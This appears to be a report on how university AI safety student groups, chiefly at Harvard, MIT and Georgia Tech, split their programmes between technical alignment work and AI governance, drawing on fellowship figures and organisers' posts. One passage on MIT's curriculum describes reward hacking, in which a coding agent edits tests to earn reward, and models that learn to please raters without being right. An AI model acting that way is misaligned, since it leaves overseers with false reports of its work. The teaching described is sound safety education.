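# How University AI Safety Student Groups Divide Their Work Between Technical Research and Governance

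## The groups, the two kinds of work, and how to measure the split

An AI safety student group is a university club whose members study how to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It is usually run by a handful of undergraduates and postgraduates with some money for food, books and speakers. Each term they recruit newcomers, lead them through readings on the risks of AI, and steer the keenest towards research, jobs or organising the group the next year. They teach both machine learning research that could make AI systems safer and the laws, standards and company rules that govern the people who build those systems. The term AI safety covers both kinds of work, and a small club has to choose how to divide its time between them.

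The clubs are young. In a forum post of 30 June 2022, an organiser at Georgia Tech knew of only 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activities, and that November the same organiser put the number at about 30. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a digest of opinions from organisers of 13 groups, gives a later worldwide total of about 70. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities in July 2026, though they run a scheme for starting new groups and have some interest in showing a gap. Many groups grew out of campus clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts risks from AI among its main concerns. They have since become more independent. In a poll of about 15 organisers at a workshop, nine disagreed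 that it was fine to share socials with the effective altruism club, and three and a half votes were in favour.

### What a group does in a term

Most members join through an introductory fellowship, a free reading group of about six to ten weekly meetings, in small cohorts with a facilitator. Despite the name, it usually pays participants nothing. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) describes its version in *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*. In-person cohorts meet for two hours over lunch or dinner and do the week's reading in the room, while online cohorts meet for one hour and read beforehand. Organisers in the workshop poll preferred reading in the room by nine votes to two, on the grounds that many participants do not read thoroughly at home. They also favoured, by the same margin, admitting fewer than half of applicants.

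Even a technical fellowship at this level is mostly reading and discussion. The organisers voted seven to two and a half against including hands-on work, such as writing code, in introductory fellowships. Technical and policy cohorts would look much the same to an observer, except for the papers they read.

People who finish the fellowship can often become members, and much of the rest of the term's programme is for them, with general meetings, a reading group for new papers, socials every week or two, and a retreat or workshop. Groups also host speakers. All the organisers in the poll thought good speakers improved a group's standing on campus, but they split six to four on whether talks bring in new fellows. They were also divided about research projects (seven for, five against), because groups that had tried to run research in-house had at most mixed success. Many organisers would rather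 send promising members to outside programmes such as SPAR, which matches students with research mentors.

### A technical week and a governance week

Technical work is machine learning research and training aimed at making AI systems safe. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It also includes interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network, and evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do. Governance work is the study and practice of the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that steer AI. Policy is the part that concerns governments.

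MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) publishes a curriculum that includes a week on each kind of work. *Week 2* covers reward misspecification. Developers train many systems by rewarding them, but they can rarely write down exactly what they want in a form a machine can optimise, so they reward a measurable proxy. Training then pushes the system to maximise the proxy. If a coding agent is rewarded for every test its program passes, it can earn as much reward by editing the tests as by fixing the program. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

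The session then covers a common remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model trains to score well on that prediction. The prediction is a better stand-in for what people want than most hand-written rules, but training on it rewards answers that look good to the rater, so a model can learn to look good without being right. By the end of the week, fellows should be able to explain what the method improves and which problems it leaves unsolved. Other groups teach the same material. *CAIAC Papers Week 1* (2025), a student's notes from the Columbia AI Alignment Club's technical fellowship, begins with the same DeepMind article on specification gaming that MIT assigns and concludes that formal reward functions are brittle even in simple tasks.

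MAIA's *Week 7* covers liability, chips and export controls. Tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, fits AI badly. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer took too little care. Strict liability drops that requirement, and some American states are writing their own statutes. Fellows compare these approaches, then study compute governance, which means steering AI through the specialised chips that large models need. Very few companies make these chips, so a government can track who holds them (visibility), influence who gets them (allocation) and cut off those who break the rules (enforcement). The week also covers how well American export controls have held back China's AI industry.

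Harvard's policy fellowship goes more slowly. The third week of a draft AISST syllabus has 70 minutes of reading on the White House's 2023 executive order and a proposal for regulating the most advanced models. The fourth week covers audits and starts with half an hour on a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues about testing models for extreme risks.

AISST's two introductory fellowships call for different preparation. The *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* is for people who already know the basics of deep neural networks and reinforcement learning. For the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, experience in AI or technology policy is helpful but not necessary.

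Some work is both technical research and governance. Technical governance is technical research that supports rule-making, such as audits, evaluations, and hardware that lets an outsider verify how someone is using their chips. A law that requires developers to test a model before release needs a test that works, and building one is a machine learning problem. Harvard's policy fellows discuss how regulators could audit the most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, and how hardware mechanisms could keep powerful models away from irresponsible users. Technical programmes cover this work too. TAISI's *Alignment Fellowship F25* (2025), at a Toronto group, includes a week on technical governance, the seventh. Groups also differ in where they teach evaluations. The policy fellowship at BAIST, the Brown AI Safety Team, has a session on auditing and evaluations, while MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*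 (2026) puts evaluations in the same week as interpretability. Anyone who sorts sessions by programme title will therefore count similar sessions as technical on one campus and as governance on another.

### Alignment as the early default

In the first years, the course most groups taught was about alignment. Richard Ngo, who by 2022 worked on governance at OpenAI, wrote the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum in January 2021. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* sets out eight weeks of reading and a final project for groups of four to six people, who meet for an hour and a half. The first half makes the case for worrying about AGI, and the second covers proposed technical solutions.

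The Georgia Tech organiser's post of June 2022 lists nine groups that had run the alignment version of this course in the semester that had just ended: Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Columbia had taught its own curriculum. The organiser gave governance one short sentence, noting that only a handful of groups had any programming on it. Yet the organiser also recommended a governance curriculum from Cambridge to anyone starting a group, so a lack of teaching material cannot fully explain why so few groups had governance programming.

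Recruitment probably mattered as much. The organiser advised newcomers to advertise to computer science students through departmental mailing lists, and most of the suggestions for building skills were technical: take a deep learning course, replicate a paper, apply for a machine learning internship. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* explains that the founders presented the group as primarily a research group because this helped to attract members, and that research gave those members legitimacy when they looked for technical jobs. Clubs that recruit computer scientists by promising research will mostly get people who want to do research, some of whom become the next organisers.

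Governance had a marginal place in the standard course. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* lists it as the default topic for the last of seven weeks, but participants could instead choose agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, and so finish the course without studying any governance.

### Measuring the split

A group's division of effort can be measured by the programmes it offers, the number of applicants and places for each, retention (the share of starters still attending at the end, or at the date of the report), the roles its organisers hold, the research it produces and the jobs its members take. Most of the figures come from organisers, who write partly to recruit students and impress funders.

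Programmes are the easiest to count because groups advertise them, but a count would treat short and long programmes as equal. The *Winter 2026 AI Governance Fellowship*, run by AI Safety & Governance at NU, at Northwestern, met on four or five Thursdays for an hour, or an hour and a half for those who stayed, which makes four to seven and a half hours in total. Harvard's summer 2025 policy fellowship ran for seven weeks, with 14 hours in person, according to AISST.

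The numbers of students who apply, enrol and stay can differ greatly within a single programme. In autumn 2022 the joint fellowship at Harvard and MIT drew over 230 applicants, enrolled about 130 and, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, still had about 60 attending when its organisers reported. Applications mostly measure interest and publicity. Places depend on how many competent facilitators a group can find, and retention depends on the quality of the sessions and, according to organisers, the food. Comparing a technical track with a policy track is harder when only the technical one requires machine learning, because the prerequisite reduces applications even if just as many students are interested.

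Organisers' roles are a better sign of commitment than enrolment, because organisers have to give up their own time. NAISI, the student group at Nottingham, names one organiser for its technical stream and one for its governance stream, which looks like an even split. But one graduation can leave a stream without an organiser, and the organisers of the 13 groups called succession a significant challenge.

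Research output depends heavily on who is available to supervise. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by organisers with ties to Georgia Tech, reports that for a long time only the most involved members, most of them organisers, did any technical or governance research, because qualified mentors were scarce. A group with no governance papers may still have many members who want to write one but have no professor to supervise them.

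Job placements are the measure closest to the groups' purpose, but they are the hardest to count. Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative claims more than 15 placements in AI safety roles for 2025–26. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that supports student organisers, counted around 80 people who had taken full-time roles after its programmes. Its staff used an AI agent to find out what past participants now do, then checked each case by hand and counted only jobs at employers that met a fairly high standard. However, the total combines technical and policy organisations and includes people who came through SPAR and never joined a club. Kairos also acknowledges that it is hard to be sure how many would have taken such roles anyway.

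A group's job figures may reflect the interests of five or six committee members more than anything it taught. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* points out that the most impactful careers to come out of groups have often been the organisers' own. The University of British Columbia group fits this pattern. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh reported more than 50 participants but only modest movement into careers, while for some organisers running the club was their first real connection to the field. So a club could fill two equal tracks every term and still send almost everyone it places into technical work.

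### Where governance can go

Groups have settled on a handful of arrangements, and some have moved from one to another.

- One mixed curriculum. Everybody reads everything. MIT's summer 2026 course is of this kind, with one governance week out of eight, and the squeeze shows in the reading lists: 33 items for the governance week against nine for reward misspecification. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, teaches both subjects in one course and warns that people who know one of them well may find the other less interesting.
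- Parallel tracks, meaning a technical and a policy version of the introductory fellowship. Harvard does this. Its technical fellows do not discuss governance at all, though AISST lets people take both. The cost is two sets of facilitators and some duplication, since the policy syllabus spends its first two weeks on how neural networks work and why AI might be dangerous.
- A common start followed by specialisation. The group teaches that shared ground once, and participants choose a direction when they know enough to choose. The risk is that a policy student who came for the policy half has stopped attending by the time it begins.
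- A governance team or working group with its own leaders inside the larger club. It can go beyond reading. *The short timelines strategy* recommends answering requests for comment, in which American agencies invite the public's views on proposed rules, as a test of whether a student suits policy work.
- A separate club. George Washington University has a student group for AI policy alone, whose founding is the subject of *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*. Outside support does not depend on staying together: the notice that Topaz posted for Pathfinder, the Kairos programme that funds and mentors organisers, invites leaders of policy groups on the same terms as leaders of technical ones. A club of this kind can recruit in law and international affairs without first explaining why it meets in the computer science building, but it has to find its own organisers from the first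 day.

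## Harvard and MIT

At the start of the autumn term of 2022, the AI safety students at Harvard and MIT, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, were in effect one club. About 15 people from the two universities met weekly to read alignment papers. Three months later there were two large organisations, MAIA at MIT and the Harvard AI Safety Team, now called AISST. They have the same parent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), and largely the same funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Student AI Safety Groups*, a single grant of $1,170,000 went to the operating costs of both. Yet by 2026 they taught governance quite differently, and funding or management is unlikely to explain the difference.

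### Who stayed in autumn 2022

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written by the organisers of both groups, covers that first term. The organisers put most of their effort into an introductory fellowship based on Richard Ngo's alignment curriculum, which they extended to ten weekly two-hour meetings. They had planned to spend more time on machine learning training and research, but they received over 230 applications, many of them strong, and enrolled about 130 people in 13 reading groups. About 60 were still attending late in the term. The organisers also ran two small governance fellowships, in which 14 of the 15 people who started were continuing.

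That makes retention about 46% on the technical side and 93% on the governance side. Chance alone is a poor explanation for this gap, which suggests that either the fellows or the groups themselves were different. If each governance fellow had been as likely to leave as a technical one, at least 14 of the 15 would have stayed only about once in 6,000 tries. This calculation treats the fellows' decisions as independent, which is not true of friends in a reading group, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

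A commenter who was organising at Stanford guessed that the governance fellows stayed because most were already interested in AI governance, and that a larger programme would retain a much smaller share of its members. The organisers did not reply, and they published nothing about what the 15 fellows had known or done beforehand, so the guess can only be tested indirectly.

Organisers at Harvard and MIT publicised their programmes on the mailing lists and course sites of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and through friends of existing members. They describe no comparable effort among law or policy students. Students who joined a governance reading group had probably looked for one or knew an organiser.

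For their next governance project, the two groups advertised a policy workshop for February 2023. It had a separate category for Harvard and MIT students who were interested in AI policy but had not yet engaged much with catastrophic risks. Those students had to attend three two-hour reading sessions first. The organisers evidently thought the autumn fellowships had not reached some policy students on both campuses.

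If the commenter was right, most of the gap would disappear in a bigger programme. Suppose the organisers had added 115 ordinary recruits to the 15 governance fellows, to match the size of the technical fellowship, and these recruits had left at the same rate as the technical fellows. About 67 of the 130 would have stayed, or 52%, roughly five points higher than in the technical fellowship.

Some other possible explanations have nothing to do with commitment. The governance groups had seven or eight people each, while the technical groups had ten, which the same commenter suspected was too many. The organisers also reported much heavier losses at MIT than at Harvard, which they blamed on a late start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends joining together, and perhaps a dislike of reading groups peculiar to MIT. They gave no separate figures, but technical retention must have been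 above 46% at Harvard and below 46% at MIT. They also did not say which campus the governance groups met on. If both met in the Harvard office, part of the difference in retention between the subjects comes from the difference between the campuses.

*AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* reports that participants in Harvard's technical reading groups rated the programme 8.6 out of 10. Their average interest in a career in AI safety rose from 4.7 before the programme to 7.4 after it. The organisers warned that selection effects probably explained part of this rise, and they listed a high bar for admission among the reasons the groups went well.

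The proper test would be retention in a large policy cohort recruited from people with no previous connection to the group. Harvard has since run cohorts that might qualify, but AISST's fellowship pages give the number of applicants and the acceptance rate, not attendance. The commenter's suggestion is plausible and probably explains much of the gap, so the 93% is not good evidence that governance fellowships retain members better than technical ones.

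### Selling alignment as an interesting problem

The 2022 organisers listed targeted outreach first among the things that had worked. They presented alignment mainly as a set of unusual technical problems that were also extremely important, and kept the ethical case in the background. They wanted people to come to AI safety for reasons beyond existential risk or effective altruism. Someone who finds arguments about human extinction far-fetched, or who dislikes effective altruists, may still want to know what happens inside a neural network and come to a reading group about it.

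The organisers had members send direct messages to likely recruits who shared their major or problem-set group, and wrote different emails for different audiences. They put the keenest and most technically skilled participants in touch with professional researchers. Nearly all the facilitators had done research on the topic they were teaching, which made the programme more credible to graduate students.

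The fellows' preferences partly support the approach. Many named recent interpretability work as their favourite part of the course. Specification gaming was also popular, as was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. But interpretability was not covered until weeks seven and eight, when many people had already left, and the organisers concluded that they should teach the technical material earlier.

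In the comments under the same report, one of them gave a reason for doing the opposite. This organiser wrote that advertising a programme about AI attracts plenty of people who are excited by AI but do not care much about safety, and that many of those who joined the group's research programme seemed to be like this. The standard curriculum had an advantage because it began with several weeks on safety, so people who were not interested could drop out before the group had put effort into teaching them machine learning.

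This changes how to interpret the 46%. If the early weeks are meant partly to deter people who only want to learn about AI, the organisers were content to lose some of the 70 who left. Opening with interpretability would probably have kept more participants, but more of them would have gone on to ordinary AI jobs.

A commenter on *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the post from earlier in 2022, also had doubts. The commenter had long recommended "nerdsniping", or drawing clever people in with an irresistible puzzle, but was no longer sure it worked. They were glad that it seemed to have worked at Harvard, but wondered whether this was only because the founders had done ordinary outreach first. Nobody has run the comparison that would settle this. The autumn campaign came after that first round and also had a new office, food at the meetings and several organisers working close to full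 time, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of the pitch alone.

The organisers sent advanced mathematics classes a pitch about fascinating technical problems, which gave government students no reason to apply. The ratio of 130 technical fellows to 15 governance fellows therefore reflects where the organisers advertised much more than how many students at the two universities would have liked to study AI policy.

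### Whether a technical group should bother with governance

A founder of the AI safety group at the University of Southern California asked the organisers in the comments how valuable they thought their governance track was compared with the technical ones. The founder considered governance important and did not want the whole field to be technical, but everyone in the group was better at technical subjects than at philosophy, politics or economics. The founder asked whether it was worth the effort to recruit non-technical members and run a governance track the next semester, or whether that effort would do more good spent on existing members.

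An organiser from the Harvard and MIT side replied at length to some of the questions and said that busy colleagues might answer the others, but none did. The reply covered research, reading groups and the choice of curriculum, but not governance. For a technically skilled person who had finished the introductory fellowship, the organiser would put research first, then more machine learning training, then reading groups, and outreach last. Nobody answered the Stanford commenter's question about whether the groups planned to expand their governance programme.

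The ranking came from a question about people with good technical skills, so it should not be read as a judgment against governance. The organiser's advice on research is a more useful hint. The California group had no experienced mentors, and the organiser advised it not to start a research programme, saying that badly supervised projects frustrate students and can put them off the subject. Machine learning training would be almost as valuable and much easier to do well. By the same reasoning, a club of programmers with nobody who understands legislation should hesitate before opening a policy track, and should perhaps send interested members elsewhere. The California group eventually settled on teaching both subjects in one course.

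The Harvard and MIT groups next expanded their governance work with a policy workshop, which they announced in *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)*. It ran over the Presidents' Day weekend of 2023 in Arlington, just outside Washington. CBAI supported the workshop, and travel and housing were paid for. Students and early-career professionals from anywhere could apply if they already worked on risks from AI or had engaged with them. The organisers said they were especially interested in people with a technical background who wanted to explore governance.

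The programme covered the inputs to AI progress (hardware, algorithms and data) and how regulators could act on each, the prospects for international coordination, and whether advanced AI would concentrate power in one place or spread it among several. Participants also met people who worked in technology policy and national security, and role-played an AI crisis. The groups' first large governance event was therefore partly a way to draw technical people towards policy, which is an easier answer to the Californian question than recruiting a new kind of member. The groups had to hold it away from home because the professionals were in Washington, and the contact for enquiries had a Georgetown University address.

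### Harvard keeps two fellowships

In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported on a group of 35 Harvard and MIT students, with about 50 others in its fellowship. By the summer of 2024, AISST was offering two eight-week fellowships, one technical and one on policy. According to *2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston* (2024), both were open to students at any Boston university, including MIT, and to recent graduates and professionals who would be in the city the following year. The group has offered both fellowships ever since.

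For spring 2026, AISST reported that its policy fellowship had previously received over 100 applications and accepted about half. If a typical intake is therefore around 50, governance teaching has more than tripled from 15 participants in autumn 2022. The technical fellowship also receives over 100 applications each semester and accepts around half. On these numbers, the two subjects are now about equally popular, whereas the ratio was previously nine to one.

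Neither figure has a date. AISST used the same sentence about policy applicants a year earlier, so it is not evidence of growth between 2025 and 2026, and it may describe one good term. The technical fellowship's machine learning prerequisite also lowers its numbers. Still, a hundred applications for a policy reading group is far more than the 2022 organisers had reason to expect.

Past policy fellows have included undergraduates, students at Harvard's law school, business school and Kennedy School (its school of government), and doctoral students in engineering and other subjects, some of them from MIT. AISST tries to put people with similar backgrounds in the same cohort, which a group with only 15 fellows could not do. This matters for teaching because a lawyer and a doctoral student in computer science need different parts of a syllabus explained to them.

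The questions have changed as well. In spring 2025 AISST listed four. Two were about the pace of AI progress and the risks from misuse and misalignment, and two were about technical governance, covering audits of the most advanced systems and hardware controls. Neither technical governance question is on the spring 2026 list. Fellows are now asked to weigh pausing AI development against American dominance and against international cooperation, and to consider how far the United States should coordinate with China on safety. The list also covers liability rules, the record of American export controls, and the use of early measures, such as compulsory disclosure by AI companies, to keep later regulation possible.

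Fellows probably still read about audits under one of these headings, but the emphasis has moved from engineering problems to government decisions. That would suit law and public policy students, and it would also have made the policy fellowship harder to mistake for an easier version of the technical one.

After the fellowships, AISST brings the two subjects back together. It accepts either fellowship as preparation for membership, and all members share the same workspace and weekly meetings, where they work on both alignment research and policy proposals. The guests it names are mostly technical, so policy students will hear more about AI research than about law. Of the twelve, two are law professors, Lawrence Lessig and Jonathan Zittrain. Most of the others are computer scientists or researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems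 that may be misaligned.

### MIT's single curriculum

MIT's group, MAIA, probably once split its reading group into two tracks. A former version of its website advertised a semester-long reading group with a technical machine learning track and a policy track, each with a separate application. The surviving copy found for this report is undated and hosted outside MIT, so it does not show when the tracks began or ended, or whether the policy track attracted many people. The page dates from after the group's founding in 2022 and before the summer of 2026, when the fellowship had one curriculum for everybody.

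MAIA's *Get Involved* describes the fellowship that began on 28 September 2026. It runs for eight weeks in sections of about ten, with two facilitators and dinner, and covers the course of AI development, evidence of misalignment, routes to catastrophe, technical approaches, the policy landscape and careers. The organisers especially encourage people with machine learning experience to apply, but do not require it. For students who want more policy, the page advertises Harvard's fellowship directly below, as the work of a sister organisation.

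The arrangement makes sense for a group with few organisers, because two policy fellowships two subway stops apart would compete for facilitators and for the more interested students. Harvard is also the likelier place for two cooperating groups to pool their policy teaching, since it has a law school and a school of government. These reasons are a guess, as MAIA does not explain the change on its fellowship page.

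This arrangement gives MIT students less time on governance, however. The one governance week in MAIA's course takes about two hours, while Harvard's policy fellows get sixteen. An MIT student who wants the full sixteen hours has to apply to the Harvard programme, which rejects about half its applicants, and the only MIT students AISST mentions among its past policy fellows are doctoral students. MAIA's description of what the fellows discuss is also out of date, as it still includes questions about audits and hardware that AISST had dropped from its own list by the spring.

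The comparison is less one-sided in reach, because every MIT fellow who stays until the governance week learns something about the subject, while Harvard's technical fellowship leaves it out. Harvard is far ahead in total hours of governance teaching. Its fifty policy fellows receive sixteen hours each, or 800 in all, and MIT would need 400 fellows in its mixed course to match that with its one governance session. MAIA says it has over 300 active members altogether.

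The rest of MAIA's programme is mostly technical. Members get computing power, weekly research discussions and a version of ARENA, a practical course in machine learning for safety research, with paid teaching assistants. The group also runs an intensive machine learning bootcamp with CBAI outside term, using the same ARENA material, for people who know Python and some linear algebra. MAIA lists no governance equivalent. None of the seven people it names on its executive board has governance in their title. The group counts 43 papers by its members and alumni but does not separate governance papers from the rest.

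MAIA also has ties to governance. Its faculty adviser, the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. MAIA introduces itself as a club for people worried about human extinction due to AI. This is a blunter appeal than the 2022 organisers would have chosen, and it doesn't assume an interest in machine learning. Some of its alumni work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, and others work elsewhere in policy and government.

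The Harvard and MIT groups still hold a joint weekend workshop on research and policy every semester. The April 2025 workshop was heavily technical, judging by the list of talks that CAIAC, the Columbia AI Alignment Club, published after attending. Two of the six speakers were university computer scientists, and the others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The OpenAI speaker worked on the company's Preparedness team, which assesses models for severe risks, so his work and the METR researcher's were both close to technical governance. None of the speakers came from a government, a law school or a policy institute.

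### What Harvard's schools supplied

Harvard's policy fellowship has related organisations on campus that MAIA lacks at MIT. The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a Harvard research centre, invited AI governance experts to give one-hour talks in a series it ran with AISST in autumn 2024 and spring 2025. The centre lists both terms under *Student Leaders In AI*, its programme for students interested in AI, which had more than 35 participants from ten Harvard schools in May 2024. The centre's contacts make it easier for a student club to get policy speakers, and its involvement gives people outside computer science a reason to come.

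At Harvard Law School, a student group, the Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association, directs students interested in AI policy to AISST. Its careers guide, *Getting into AI law and policy*, lists three entries under "Start here": a website about jobs in technology policy, a meeting with the association's leaders, and AISST's fellowships. The guide later lists paid fellowships in Washington, Oxford and elsewhere, including CBAI's nine-week programme in Cambridge.

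The guide also mentions that the founders of the Institute for Law & AI, which researches legal questions in AI governance, met as students at Harvard Law School. This one case does not show that the school regularly sends graduates into the field, but it helps explain why law students there might see AI governance as a career that people like them have pursued.

CBAI itself pays up to 15 people to do full-time technical and governance research in its spring fellowship in Harvard Square, which is advertised in *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety*. Members of the previous cohort had published at machine learning conferences and presented reports to policymakers in Washington. A policy fellow at Harvard can move on to paid governance research nearby if a place is available.

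The Kennedy School has its own student group, the AI & Tech Policy Caucus. On 27 March 2026 its co-chairs and the leaders of a student council on business and government held the school's first AI Policy Symposium. About 200 people from across the university attended. In an interview published by Harvard Kennedy School, the co-chairs said they had noticed growing interest among current and newly admitted students, and pointed to the dean's efforts to modernise the curriculum. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, teaches a course on the geopolitics of AI, and the dean and a colleague teach one on using generative AI for public problems.

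The co-chairs said they had once assumed that AI policy required a technical background, and wanted to correct that impression in others. One of them had worked on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament before she came to Harvard. Students like her are hard to recruit with a pitch about fascinating technical problems, and they seem to have plenty to do already.

The symposium covered a wider subject than what AISST teaches as governance. Its themes were geopolitics, governance and growth, and two of the organisers, from the business and government council, wanted to show the tension between safety and ethics on one side and industrial policy on the other. They talked about energy, rare minerals and the ambitions of the Gulf states. None of the four organisers mentioned AISST in the interview. The Berkman Klein Center's student essay contest in spring 2026 was similarly broad. The centre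 asked for essays on democracy and power, culture and creativity, and the future of work and learning, according to *Announcing the Winners of BKC's Inaugural Tech Policy Press Student Essay Contest* (2026).

Harvard's professional schools both help the safety group and compete with it. They supply most of the kinds of student that the 2022 outreach missed, and at least the law students hear about the fellowship from their own association. But a Harvard student can now spend a whole year on AI policy without discussing catastrophic risk, the one thing AISST's policy fellowship offers that the caucus does not focus on.

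Harvard's computer scientists were just as useful to the technical side. In autumn 2025 Boaz Barak taught the university's first course on AI safety, which he introduced to students in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). An agreement between the universities let MIT students take it too. Applicants had to reproduce a result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on some narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, a teaching assistant reports that 274 people filled in the interest form. Those who got in recreated important safety papers and finished with a research paper of their own. The course is much closer to research training than the introductory fellowship is, and it gives credit. A student group whose members can take such a course has less need to organise technical training itself, but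 AISST has not shifted its fellowships towards policy. It still runs one technical fellowship and one policy fellowship.

### MIT's governance competition

MIT also has governance activity outside its safety group. MIT GOV/LAB, a research group, has a reading group on AI and democracy, led by a postdoctoral researcher. The lab reported in *AI for Democracy Reading Group Presents Posters* (2026) that members showed four posters at a university symposium on the ethics of computing that April. One, by a member of the chemistry department, examined how well language models deliberate and whether they could represent American citizens better. The posters dealt with present-day politics and civic accountability, which would only partly serve a student worried about catastrophic risk.

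MAIA ran a competition in 2026 whose participants included students from Boston College, Harvard, MIT and Tufts, according to *Build Modern Tech Policy By Hiring the Students Who Already Understand It* (Carvão, 2026), published in Forbes that May. Paulo Carvão, one of the judges, was impressed and wrote that the next generation of policymakers was already drafting legislation, designing liability frameworks and rethinking how to govern infrastructure. He was also arguing that government should recruit such people, so he had some reason to be generous about the entries.

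A contest suits a group in MAIA's position better than a second fellowship would. It needs judges for a short time, while a policy track needs facilitators every week, and it can draw on the whole city. Boston College and Harvard have law schools and Tufts has a school of international affairs, while MIT has neither. Entrants also have to produce something, such as a draft bill or a liability scheme, which an eight-week reading group does not require. The contest does not settle what MIT students who want to continue should do next, and MAIA still recommends that they apply to Harvard.

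## Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech, in Atlanta, is mainly an engineering university. Its student group, the AI Safety Initiative, began teaching governance later than Harvard's group, which had a law school and a school of government on campus, with many students likely to want a course on AI policy. In the 2024–25 academic year, the Georgia Tech group's introductory fellowship was entirely technical. In 2025–26 the group ran both a technical and a policy fellowship, with a quarter of the places in policy.

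Gaurav Sett founded the group in 2022. He has since become a doctoral student at the RAND School of Public Policy, according to an April 2026 article on Georgia Tech's website.

### A fellowship for programmers

The spring 2025 fellowship lasted six weeks. *AI Safety Fellowship* (2025), a notice on Georgia Tech's website, promised that fellows would learn how to write human values into an objective function, how people can oversee models efficiently, how to make models withstand inputs meant to fool them, and how to work out the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. None of these topics concerned law or government. AISI's *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, the form for the same term, required applicants to state their technical experience, with a list that included data structures, linear algebra and multivariable calculus. Public policy students could apply, but the question would not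 have encouraged them to.

Over the year the group received more than 160 applications and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, so between 96 and 128 people took part. The organisers condensed the syllabus from a course by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* estimates that fewer than a fifth of fellows became engaged members, but that over 90% of the group's organisers and engaged members were past fellows. A student who cared about AI policy therefore had little chance of a say in what the group did without first completing a technical course.

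The group's outreach also favoured programmers. It ran a track on evaluations at AI ATL, the university's largest AI hackathon, and 16 teams, or about 50 people, entered. Yixiong, one of the group's directors, thought six of the entries were solid. One of the three talks, by a speaker from METR, touched on governance. About half of the entrants went on to take the fellowship, which is a technical course, or become engaged members, so the event brought more technical students into the group.

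### Two comments to Washington

In February 2025, members helped demonstrate AI risks to congressional staff in Washington. The event raised the group's standing on campus and revived interest in its governance work, which from then on was mostly writing.

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments by 15 March for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Just Security. The office that coordinates federal computing research then asked for comments by 29 May on a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) concerned the role that only the federal government can play in AI research over the next three to five years.

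The group answered both requests. The organisers put out a call for researchers, picked about 12 members and finished the writing in roughly three weeks, with what they called panicked meetings. It was the first time they could directly include public policy students and faculty, and the effort became a governance working group.

The organisers recommend writing federal comments because it is an easy way to engage people on campus and later governance work can refer to the finished text. The format probably helps in other ways too. A comment is due within a few weeks, so nobody has to commit to a year of meetings. It also needs people who can write for officials, and a policy professor can improve a draft in an afternoon without knowing anything about alignment. A technical group normally has little to offer such people, but it needed their help with the comment.

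The comments were useful on campus, but there is no sign that they changed either plan, and the organisers do not claim that they did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several established policy centres also answered the first request, so a dozen students were unlikely to have much influence.

Two other events that spring drew people from outside computing. One was a forum the group held in the business school on 7 March, open to researchers, students, industry and the public. Attendees could choose between a technical workshop on building malicious agents and a governance workshop on forecasting and AI legislation (*Spring AI Safety Forum*, 2025). The organisers found that the forum reached many people who were not undergraduates. A few months later, the group offered the same choice between technical work and governance in its fellowships.

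In April the group and the university's Model UN club ran a half-day crisis simulation for faculty. Players represented governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as AI-assisted attacks and tension over Taiwan escalated. Parv Mahajan, who directed the simulation, recalled in Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation*, which he posted himself, that he was surprised when the player for China closed the borders and brought back lockdowns. The organisers had adapted the exercise from one by AI Futures, a forecasting group, for people with no technical background. They later counted it among the few things that attracted senior faculty, even though some professors found the premises ridiculous.

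It is unclear how much the working group did afterwards. The organisers do not mention the group in their retrospective on 2025–26, although they refer in passing to a policy lead. They had also planned to brief local politicians, business leaders and community leaders because they expected AI to become a voting issue, but a year later they report no such briefings. The most visible governance programme after the comments was the new policy fellowship.

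### Who applied in 2025–26

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative published the following figures in July 2026 in a post advising other groups. The acceptance rates are calculated from its numbers, and the autumn acceptances are approximate.

| | Technical, autumn 2025 | Policy, autumn 2025 | Technical, spring 2026 | Policy, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 150 | 94 | 88 | 27 |
| from undergraduates | 67 | 19 | 50 | 15 |
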